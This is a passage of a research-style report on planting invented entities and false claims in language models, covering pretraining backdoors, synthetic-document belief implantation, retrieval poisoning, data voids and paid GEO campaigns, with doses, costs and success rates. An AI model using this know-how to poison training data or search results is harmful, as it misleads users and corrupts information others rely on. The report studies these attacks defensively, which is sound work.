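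Post-training can remove a planted behaviour when it teaches the opposite. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and it almost stopped switching to German. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. A developer can hardly do the same for a fabricated institute, because the post-training data would have to contradict claims the developer doesn't know about.

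Post-training doesn't always remove more of a planted behavior from larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor at a 0.1% rate and tracked it through three stages of clean post-training. In a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary text as the trigger, the planted output appeared for about 92% of triggered prompts after every stage. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through post-training, the reverse of what Graf and colleagues found for brand preferences. However, the backdoor study counted a prompt if just one of 32 attempts produced the planted output, so a small remaining tendency could look like near-total success by this measure and almost nothing in a test of average preference.

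### Ten trillion tokens

The two rules give very different estimates for a large modern corpus. The table applies them to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, using Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens per document. The last column accounts for the filters, which by the earlier estimate would keep between 5.5% and 13.6% of the pages a crawler fetches.

| Rule | Planted tokens | Documents in the corpus | Pages fetched by the crawler |
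|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number | 420,000 | 250 | 1,800 to 4,500 |
| Share of 0.001% | 100 million | About 60,000 | 440,000 to 1.1 million |
| Share of 0.1% | 10 billion | About 6 million | 44 to 108 million |

A single operator could publish a few thousand pages. The 0.001% rule requires about 240 times as many documents. At the crawl's average of 65 pages per domain, those documents would have to come from roughly 7,000 to 17,000 sites. The upper end is about the number of French-language sites on Jean-Marc Manach's list of news sites with nonexistent reporters. Large advertising networks produce hundreds of thousands of pages, but those pages are not all about one institute.

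Neither figure is a measured minimum for a corpus of this size. The 0.001% rate was the lowest that Graf and colleagues tried, and it visibly affected all five models before post-training. The constant number comes from corpora of at most 260 billion tokens, and applying it to 10 trillion assumes it still holds in a corpus 38 times larger.

Forgetting is a good reason to doubt that assumption. In the 260-billion-token corpus, the planted documents were about a billion tokens apart. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be about 40 billion tokens apart. According to the forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured for facts in a 7-billion-parameter model, about half of the gain from each document would remain after a billion tokens, but less than a tenth after 40 billion. The number of documents required could therefore stay flat for corpora of up to hundreds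 of billions of tokens and then rise. This would also reconcile Souly and colleagues' results with the evidence that a model needs to meet a fact frequently, because none of their runs left gaps long enough for most of the gain to fade.

When Souly and colleagues kept training one of their poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the backdoor weakened roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern for facts about invented entities.

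Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the training of the two Apertus models to test very low doses at full scale. They planted false facts about Pokémon, a subject they chose because errors would do little harm. Each false fact appeared in 50 documents, written as fan-site posts, dialogues and dense paragraphs that repeated the claim in different words. They also planted 50 conversations, each included twice, to teach the models to answer in German after a trigger.

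Even if each Pokémon document were as long as Souly and colleagues' average, 50 of them would make up less than a millionth of one per cent of 15 trillion tokens. If a false fact survived in the models at that share, it would be strong evidence against the share rule. A negative result would be less informative, because even 100 documents failed to create a backdoor in much smaller corpora, and the web is full of correct information about Pokémon.

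Another part of the planted data is closer to the case of a fabricated institute. It describes 100 invented events, with 15 documents for each. The researchers kept one group of documents out of training and repeated three other groups 10, 100 and 1,000 times. Nothing else in the corpus should contradict these events, so comparing the groups can show how often an uncontested claim must be repeated among 15 trillion tokens for a model to learn it. Apertus's training also left some tokens out of the learning signal to prevent word-for-word copying, which could make its results differ from those of an ordinary model. The models and the planted texts are public, so anyone can test what the models learned.

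### Whether an invented name works like a trigger

Invented names and backdoor triggers are both rare, and no other text contradicts what the planted documents associate with them. A model might therefore learn about the Tarnwick Institute from as few documents as it needs to learn a backdoor, and from fewer than it would need to change what it says about Boeing. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here compares an invented name, a trigger and a real company at the same dose.

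*Layer of Truth* provides the best support for the idea that uncontested claims are easier to plant. It continued the training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that gave the wrong answer. This is a share of the statements about those facts, not of all the training text. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the wrong answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% false the figure was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% at every model size.

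All statements about an invented institute are false from the start. The model also has no earlier knowledge of it to overwrite, whereas the Qwen models had presumably already learned most of the facts they were tested on. That knowledge probably helps explain why fewer than a third of their answers were wrong when the new text was evenly split between true and false statements. A claim about Tarnwick should therefore be easier to plant than a false claim about the capital of France that appears equally often. But the additional training text covered only these 52 facts, so the experiment can't show how many documents would be enough among trillions of unrelated tokens.

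Rarity may not make poisoning easier. *Layer of Truth* found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though the false statements about each fact followed the same schedule. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed a similar pattern. At the same poison rate, the ordinary trigger worked for about 92% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, while a rare string worked for only 10% to 14%. The two triggers may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that rare strings are not always easier to learn.

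Models can forget planted text even when nothing else in the training data contradicts it. Souly and colleagues used a nonsense phrase in mock Latin as their trigger. The clean text almost certainly never contained the phrase, let alone contradicted it, but the trigger's effect still faded as training continued. Nothing contradicted Heritage Pie either, and models memorised it less well as the corpus grew.

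An institute's name also tends to be less distinctive than a trigger. "Tarnwick" is unusual, but "Institute for Water Policy" appears in text about real organisations, which may lead a model to produce typical details instead of the invented ones. Souly and colleagues tested for a similar confusion with phrases that resembled their trigger. Immediately after an intense dose of poisoned text, Pythia sometimes switched to German for these phrases too. With further clean training, these mistakes became much rarer well before the real trigger stopped working. A model can thus learn to tell a planted phrase from similar ones, although each trigger called for only one simple response and a model would have to learn many details about an institute.

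In small corpora, models seem to need similar numbers of exposures to learn invented facts and triggers. Gaber and colleagues' models made most of their progress on invented companies and products within about 300 exposures to each fact, and Heritage Pie needed up to 256 documents. Both numbers are close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. But the largest corpus in these two studies of invented facts contained only 7.2 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a modern one. Even if the number needed is the same in a modern corpus, a single institute may not appear in enough documents. The 6 to 14 Hanover Institute reports that might end up in a corpus are far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create even the simplest backdoor.

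## How deep an implanted belief goes and whether true text corrects it

Someone who invents the Tarnwick Institute wants a model to do more than recite its address. The model should rely on Tarnwick's studies when a user asks about water filters, and keep relying on them when the user objects. Researchers have tested how far a false claim can influence a model's answers by deliberately training it into the model, usually with far more text than one website could supply.

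### Using and defending a false claim

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The egregious ones contradict basic knowledge. One is that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The subtle ones are technical errors that sound right, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other two grades concern recent events, from either before the model's knowledge cutoff (a golfer turning down a new league in 2022) or after it (Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025).

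For each claim, a language model wrote a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true, then 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and academic papers. The documents were about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one claim at a time. For comparison, they put the claims in the system prompt of an unaltered model and tried a method that edits individual facts in the weights.

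Some tests checked whether a model would use a false claim without being asked about it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models regularly applied the false claims they had been taught in such tasks, except some egregious ones.

One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match the Fibonacci sequence. The training documents attributed it to a Dr. Elena Marconi and an "Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute", both apparently invented. When a user asked for help with a trading program, the model included the theory in its plan and cited Marconi and the institute as the basis for it.

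Other tests challenged the model's answers. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, with 59% against. A model trained on the opposite result gave the outcome as 52% to 48% in favor. When a second model challenged this over several turns, the first model supported the false result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its training documents. When challenged in the same way, models often abandoned claims that appeared only in their system prompts.

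Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, switched positions partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, even when told to look for contradictions. Belief in the egregious claims was less robust. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

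The claims also held when the researchers asked about them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. In Gaber and colleagues' much smaller models, claims had transferred little between languages. A network of sites in one language may therefore affect a large model's answers in another more than those results suggest.

### The closest match to an invented organisation

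Of the four grades, claims about events after the knowledge cutoff most resemble claims about an invented organisation, because nothing in the training text contradicts either. The after-cutoff claims were also the hardest to distinguish from genuine knowledge inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B, then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to look for a pattern that separated false statements from true ones across all subjects. The probe identified most of the false claims but missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Even where a pattern separates the two groups, the model may not disbelieve the false claims, since the pattern may reflect quirks of machine-written training text.

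These after-cutoff claims are an imperfect match for claims about an invented organisation, though. Slocum and colleagues based them on surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false versions the event usually had not happened. Models often answered that way before any training on the false claims. A model would have no similar default answer for the name of Tarnwick's founder.

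Sutradhar and Roger used harder-to-guess claims about events after the model's training cutoff, including the supposed discovery of a "chrono force" at CERN in March 2026. For each of 25 claims, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents. They also trained models to accept whatever claim appeared in a special field of the prompt. On the after-cutoff claims, these models tended to cite the prompt as their source, while the models trained on documents more often stated the claim as their own knowledge.

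Citing an invented organisation may also implant a claim as firmly as citing a real one. Slocum and colleagues revised their training documents to cite only well-known people and institutions, only believable fictional ones, or none. All three versions implanted the claims about equally firmly. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the wording may not be the cause. If these results carry over to pretraining, Tarnwick's inventor gains little by making the institute look prestigious.

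### Why stray web pages are a weaker test

These experiments used a very large amount of false text, which made up half of the training set, or about 20 million tokens on a single claim. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The 6 to 14 Hanover Institute reports that might survive filtering are a tiny fraction of that. The model also trained on the false documents last, so there was no later training to cause forgetting and no further post-training, which can remove much of a planted preference.

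A language model also revised each document to make the claim easier to learn, by supporting it more directly and agreeing with the other documents. In separate tests, consistency and directness substantially strengthened the trained model's belief, while realism mattered much less. Variety among the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. An ordinary company website, with one description repeated on every page, would lack that variety.

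Such concentrated training can also cause reality drift, in which a model becomes worse at telling real entities from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger found that their models trained on a single claim lost much of this ability. This loss may partly explain why those models accept a false claim.

These experiments show what a model can come to believe after reading a great deal of consistent text, so they do not establish that a model would defend its belief in the Tarnwick Institute after reading only ten pages about it.

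### Labels that say a document is false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model in training discounts a document that is labeled false, as a human reader normally would. They began every document with a notice that it was synthetic text inserted to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, the notice also listed the specific errors.

The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Even a notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" made no difference to the plausible claims. The model could interpret the notices, since it easily identified a labelled document as false when asked whether to trust it. Either it did not apply this ability during training, or it learned the claims anyway.

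One reason may be that training adjusts the weights to predict every sentence, even those that follow a notice saying they are fictional. For instance, a satirical site may say on each page that its institute is imaginary. Text extraction might discard the notice as boilerplate, but even if the notice survived, a model could learn about the institute as if it were real.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent belief with a different instruction. They trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said that the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer asserted the claims. The researchers suggest that it had learned them as part of a role. Web pages rarely contain such an instruction, and it was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

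None of these tests covers separate articles that expose a fabrication, such as the news reports about the Hanover Institute. Those reports contradict the site's description of itself, so a model trained on both gets conflicting information.

### When true and false text compete

Language models often give the right answer even though their training text contains many wrong ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training itself favours the truth. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, while in the other the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

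The obvious test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and checks which the model finds more probable, but this can exaggerate a preference for the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the other 50% evenly among ten errors. The correct answer beats each error by ten to one, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have produced:

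share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false*ᵢ*)]

Here P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and the sum runs over every possible false answer. Since each problem appeared once with each kind of solution, a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Model size | Random errors, pairwise test | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
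| 3.5M | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, a modest preference. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, built differently, assigned it 59.4%. Smaller models spread probability over many answers that weren't in their training data, so their low scores don't show a preference for errors.

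With the single false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any size. The scores fell slightly below 50% mainly because the false answers were shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. When the answers were equally long, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. The true version also had no advantage in a similar test on Wikipedia text, which replaced each name with the same wrong name throughout (for example, every "France" became "Japan").

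Krestnikov first explained the results by compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. If this were the cause, models should prefer the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated. In early results, going from one false rule to two did raise the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but only because the model now divided its probability between two errors. The correct answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

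He has withdrawn three claims: that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that models prefer consistent errors to the truth, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every size. The paper's title still mentions compression, but he now treats it only as a motivation for the experiments.

The finding about consistent errors has an exception. When a single false rule changed the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. His largest model has 3 billion parameters, and he makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

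### What this suggests about a network of fake sites

Suppose ten sites mention the Tarnwick Institute. If each names a different founder, the text gives a model no basis for favouring any of them. But someone who controls all ten sites can easily make them agree. Their claims would then resemble Krestnikov's single false rule, and training may do nothing to filter them out. Consistency was also important in Slocum and colleagues' documents.

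The comparison is loose because a false rule lets a model work out wrong answers to new problems, whereas ten matching web pages only repeat a claim. Krestnikov's experiment also requires a correct answer to compete with the false one, and there is no correct name for Tarnwick's founder. The experiment applies better to Tarnwick's claims about a real water filter, which independent reviewers may also have tested.

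In that case, the outcome may depend on how much text supports each side. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%. The pairwise test is reliable here because each problem had only one false answer. A network of sites could easily publish more about an obscure filter than independent reviewers have, but not more than everything written about Boeing.

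*Layer of Truth* suggests that the change can be sudden. In its experiments, which mixed true and false statements about well-known facts, a model's preference often stayed the same for a long time and then flipped quickly. The share of ambiguous answers stayed between roughly 25% and 35%, so the false text mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones rather than making the models more hesitant.

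Results can also change from one checkpoint to the next. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, gave partly trained models a list of obviously true and false claims with correct labels, then asked about surprising claims, such as the true one that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models repeatedly switched between judging whether a claim was true and whether it merely sounded true, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. The test used familiar facts, so it doesn't show that belief in an invented institute would fluctuate too, but the switching makes a measurement from a single checkpoint less reliable.

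### From answers to decisions

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that a model's false answer to a direct question poorly predicts how the model will use the claim. They continued training eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching control models on the same text with the true capitals.

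They then used the models in a game. A board shows eight cities, and the trained model answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers, so any difference in its choices must come from the model's answers.

In a direct comparison of the two capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, false training made the rule pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The table shows four of the eight models, with results after truthful training before each arrow and results after false training after it.

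| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game | True capital picked in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The game's design accounts for part of the gap. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the choice between them. But the gap was also large in the individual answers. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model gave the answer that matched the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth.

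Training on false text also caused errors with no obvious connection to Berlin. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can select a third city. Counting only the decisions that favour the planted claim would miss this damage.

A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. False training changed a correct choice to the false capital on 63 boards, and 26 of them came from those 15 cases. Models trained on the truth with different random seeds differed in this way on only about three boards.

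These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models readily used false claims in other tasks. The training text probably explains much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used varied documents that spelled out a claim's consequences, and found that this variety helped models apply the claim. A false capital of France is also closer to an egregious claim than to a plausible one. Nobody has compared both kinds of training on the same tests, but a fabricated institute described in varied, detailed reports is probably more likely to influence a model's decisions than one with a single repeated description.

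### A false story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5 on the posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

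Models trained on the false posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after unrelated text. Most of the prompts that produced these claims didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others said police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

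To find out which part of the posts mattered, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly led to no such claims. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three runs.

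As training continued, the models gave the false number less often, but conclusions drawn from their answers did not become more accurate. When asked how many people police had charged, the models gave the false figure of 183 in 22 of 48 replies early on and in 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because the models still gave large numbers. The posts don't account for all of these errors, since models trained on unrelated text were wrong in 68 of 96 checks.

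A model might likewise forget when the Tarnwick Institute was founded and who runs it, but still repeat that researchers have found a certain filter unsafe. A test that looked only for the institute's name would miss that claim.

### Training on the truth

Leaving false statements out of later training may not be enough to remove them from a model. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model answered 121 of 165 prompts with the false capital. After 2,048 more training steps on text that didn't mention the affected countries, it did so for 146. However, Chang and colleagues found that facts about invented entities faded during further training, so forgetting evidently depends on the training text and on how well the model learned the claim.

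Training on true statements worked better, at least for direct questions. In the main experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text. After 2,048 steps of correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But in the game they picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements picked the right city 88.4% of the time after the same training.

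These decisions went wrong because the models could no longer answer the game's questions. They output "true" about half the time, regardless of the right answer. The false belief was not the cause, since the rule picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The experiment therefore shows lasting damage from false training followed by correction, but gives little evidence that the original claim still affected the models' decisions.

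The damage was much smaller when false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web. The models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction, and they did not consistently do worse than models trained only on true statements. Both versions of the experiment used three runs of one model. Corrected Llama and Gemma models got worse at the game even if they had never been trained on the false statements, so some of the harm can come from the extra training alone.

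Tarnwick has no true founder or research record to teach the model, so the only possible correction is that the institute does not exist. None of these studies tested that kind of correction.

Putting true text in the prompt is quicker and can be very effective. Slocum and colleagues gave their models a simulated web search that returned a detailed, accurate account, and belief in the false claims fell substantially. Search results had a stronger effect than the same text in a system prompt, and a full account worked much better than arguing with the model. But a false account was about as effective at persuading a model that had never been trained on the claim. Models tend to favour institutional sources when sources in the prompt disagree, but *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a less credible source's claim can reverse this preference. One accurate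 page could therefore correct a chatbot that had been trained on text about Tarnwick, but one page from Tarnwick's own site could mislead a chatbot that had not.

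## How live web search puts invented entities into chatbot answers

A page from the Tarnwick site can mislead a chatbot only if the chatbot's search software finds it. Suppose a user asks, "Is the Tarnwick Institute reliable on water filters?" The model determines whether to search the web or answer from its weights, and it is more likely to search when the name was rare or absent in its training text. If it searches, it writes one or more queries, often worded differently from the user's question. A search engine returns pages, and a ranking program scores them for relevance and credibility. Text from the highest-scoring pages goes into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to some of them. The model may search several times before answering.

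Users see almost none of this. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied it from outside by putting 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recording which pages they cited. Grok and Perplexity cited pages in every answer, while Google's AI search cited pages for 81% of the questions. Citations don't always match the pages used in an answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that Gemini occasionally repeated a page's content without linking to it, and that ChatGPT occasionally listed a page whose content it had not used.

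### Retrieval and belief

A false page has to meet two conditions to change an answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) sets them out for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technical name for answering questions from fetched documents. The retrieval condition is that the system fetches the false text when the user asks the relevant question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer once the text is in its prompt. If the false answer has no other source, its probability is

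P(false answer) = P(text retrieved) × P(false answer | text retrieved)

In one experiment, researchers added five false texts for each test question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system then gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports effective attacks with a single false text per question. A large database gives little protection because the model reads only the few texts that the search returns. In pretraining, though, a larger corpus may dilute the false documents.

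However, the researchers put these texts directly into the database. On the open web, a search engine has to index a false page and rank it above others, so the 97% figure does not measure how often fabricated websites succeed.

### Why an invented name creates a data void

A page about an invented entity is much easier to retrieve because hardly any other page contains the name. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who first described data voids in search engines, identified several ways they arise, including breaking news and newly coined terms. After the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible appeared online before official information did, and people who searched for the town's name found them. The name of an invented institute is a newly coined term. Reporters fill a news void when they publish what happened, but the void around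 Tarnwick's name may last for years.

This void covers only searches for the name. If a user asks which water filter is safest, Tarnwick's page has to compete with pages from manufacturers and reviewers. Someone who invents an institute therefore usually needs people to hear its name and look it up. Guerra and colleagues call this priming. In their example, someone tells an online forum for parents that a supplement called "Ulvexa" was the only thing that helped their child, and urges the others to look it up. A parent who then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe believes they are doing independent research.

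On an ordinary results page, the parent might notice that every link leads to an obscure site, but *GEO-Flag* (2026) points out that a generated answer merges its sources and makes their origins less visible. A chatbot could reply that it found no reliable information, but Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools tested generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined.

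### Single demonstrations

Several people have planted a harmless falsehood on the web and then asked chatbots about it. The BBC's Thomas Germain invented the hot-dog-eating championship described in Schneier on Security. Ron Stoner invented a world title in the card game 6 Nimmt! and awarded it to himself. China's state broadcaster CCTV showed a test of a nonexistent smart wristband in its consumer rights programme of 15 March 2026, which aritang summarises in English. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor to promote an imaginary research technique called PedoSAT.

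| Planted falsehood | Cost or effort | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog-eating championship | 20 minutes, one article | Under 24 hours | Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated it; Claude did not |
| 6 Nimmt! world title | $12 web address, one Wikipedia edit, about 20 minutes | Not reported | Several chatbots named Stoner as champion |
| Apollo-9 wristband | 39.9 yuan (about $5) for software | Two hours | A major Chinese model recommended it |
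| PedoSAT technique | $14 | Within an hour of publication | The Chinese chatbot Doubao cited a post and repeated its details |

Each of these demonstrations used one invented subject and a few questions. They show that false claims on a web page can reach a chatbot's answer quickly and cheaply, but not how often this happens.

Germain chose a subject with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line. Chatbots sometimes said his article might be a joke, but they seemed to take it more seriously for a while after he added that it was not satire.

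Stoner's title appeared in a press release on his new website and in a Wikipedia paragraph that cited the press release. The two pages seemed to confirm each other, although he had written both. His test does not show which page had more effect. It also doesn't fully separate live search from training, because the Wikipedia paragraph had been online since early 2025. Editors removed it within minutes of him publishing his account in 2026, but by then a model could have learned the claim from a crawl.

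The Apollo-9 wristband supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and a battery with the endurance of a black hole. The software wrote and published 11 articles over three days, including eight "expert reviews". The tester then asked for a good health wristband without naming the product, and two major platforms featured the Apollo-9 prominently. An invented product can therefore appear in answers to users who have never heard of it. The day after the broadcast, a video maker got the same result with a different fake product.

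Publicity also corrected the answers. Chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 as the product from the CCTV exposé, and a reader of Schneier's blog posted a reply from Grok that described the hot-dog article as a deliberate fake. aritang explains that news coverage supplied the missing information and that the models did not get better at spotting fabrications. Fabrications that journalists don't expose are not corrected in this way.

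The PedoSAT vendor put 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertise GEO services. Entry prices for those serving English-language markets range from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most of the 13 sell monitoring and writing, which an honest business might also want. One operator told an undercover CCTV reporter that merchants use the same tools to plant negative claims about competitors.

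Invented diseases have also reached chatbot answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact*, Google's AI Overview presented "Kyloren syndrome", a disease from a parody paper named after a Star Wars character, as real, while ChatGPT noted the satire. In 2024 researchers posted fake studies of a condition called bixonimania, with authors from a nonexistent university and a statement that the entire paper was made up. Within weeks, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, and some peer-reviewed articles cited the studies. The disclaimer evidently did not stop the claim from spreading. Similarly, in Slocum and colleagues' training experiments, notices that a claim was false had little effect when the claim was plausible.

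### An invented concept and the topics that failed

In a larger experiment in April 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on three topics across nine platforms that AI search tools already cited often. One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for spacecraft fuel tanks, which the articles attributed to the equally nonexistent Stellar Orbit Fluid Dynamics Institute. Before publication, none of the ten tools could give specific information about the protocol. Within seven days, eight of them had cited the articles. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, singles out Grok, Google's AI search, Perplexity and ChatGPT, the four that mainly serve the English-language web.

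The other two topics did much worse. They were an invented ergonomic keyboard and the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The percentages below include a tool's answers only from the day it first cited an article on the topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
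| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.5% | 4.7% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Of the week's 1,004 answers, including those a tool gave before it first cited an article, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

The keyboard was also invented, but none of the four English-web tools cited it. The questions used to test it moved from what would suit a user to what to buy, so pages about real keyboards could compete, whereas nothing competed with the articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol. This is probably the main reason for the difference, but the topics differed in other ways too, and Liu and colleagues do not single out a cause.

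A chatbot can retrieve and cite a false page without repeating its claims. Perplexity cited the Cactus articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. Grok cited them in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a planted detail in 17.

A follow-up test used ten more invented entities, such as a bookstore, a theme park and a television show, with three posts about each. Nine appeared in at least one tool's answers. None of the tools cited or described the tenth, a scented storage box, in 210 answers. Eight tools cited the most successful, a photography project. Of all the answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail, so most of the answers that cited a post probably also repeated its claims.

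Chatbots can keep citing a page after it has been deleted. Liu and colleagues took down all 27 original articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol four days later, possibly from saved copies or an outdated index.

### Where the false page is published

Guerra and colleagues tested whether a single page can fill a void and found that where the page was published mattered most. They invented 56 claims, published one page about each, and waited 25 days. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. In 31% of the answers, the chatbot linked to the page, repeated its content or did both.

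| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pages on new sites that the researchers had not submitted to Google never appeared. Chatbots may therefore miss a new institute's site that nobody links to, just as Common Crawl does. An established site worked much better than a new one for Gemini, but the choice of site made little difference for ChatGPT. Each row used a different set of claims, so small differences between rows may be due to the claims.

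Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they wrote matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a platform that AI tools often cite and the other on a platform that the tools rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first in all five pairs. For one destination, they put 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and none of the tools cited any of them within a week.

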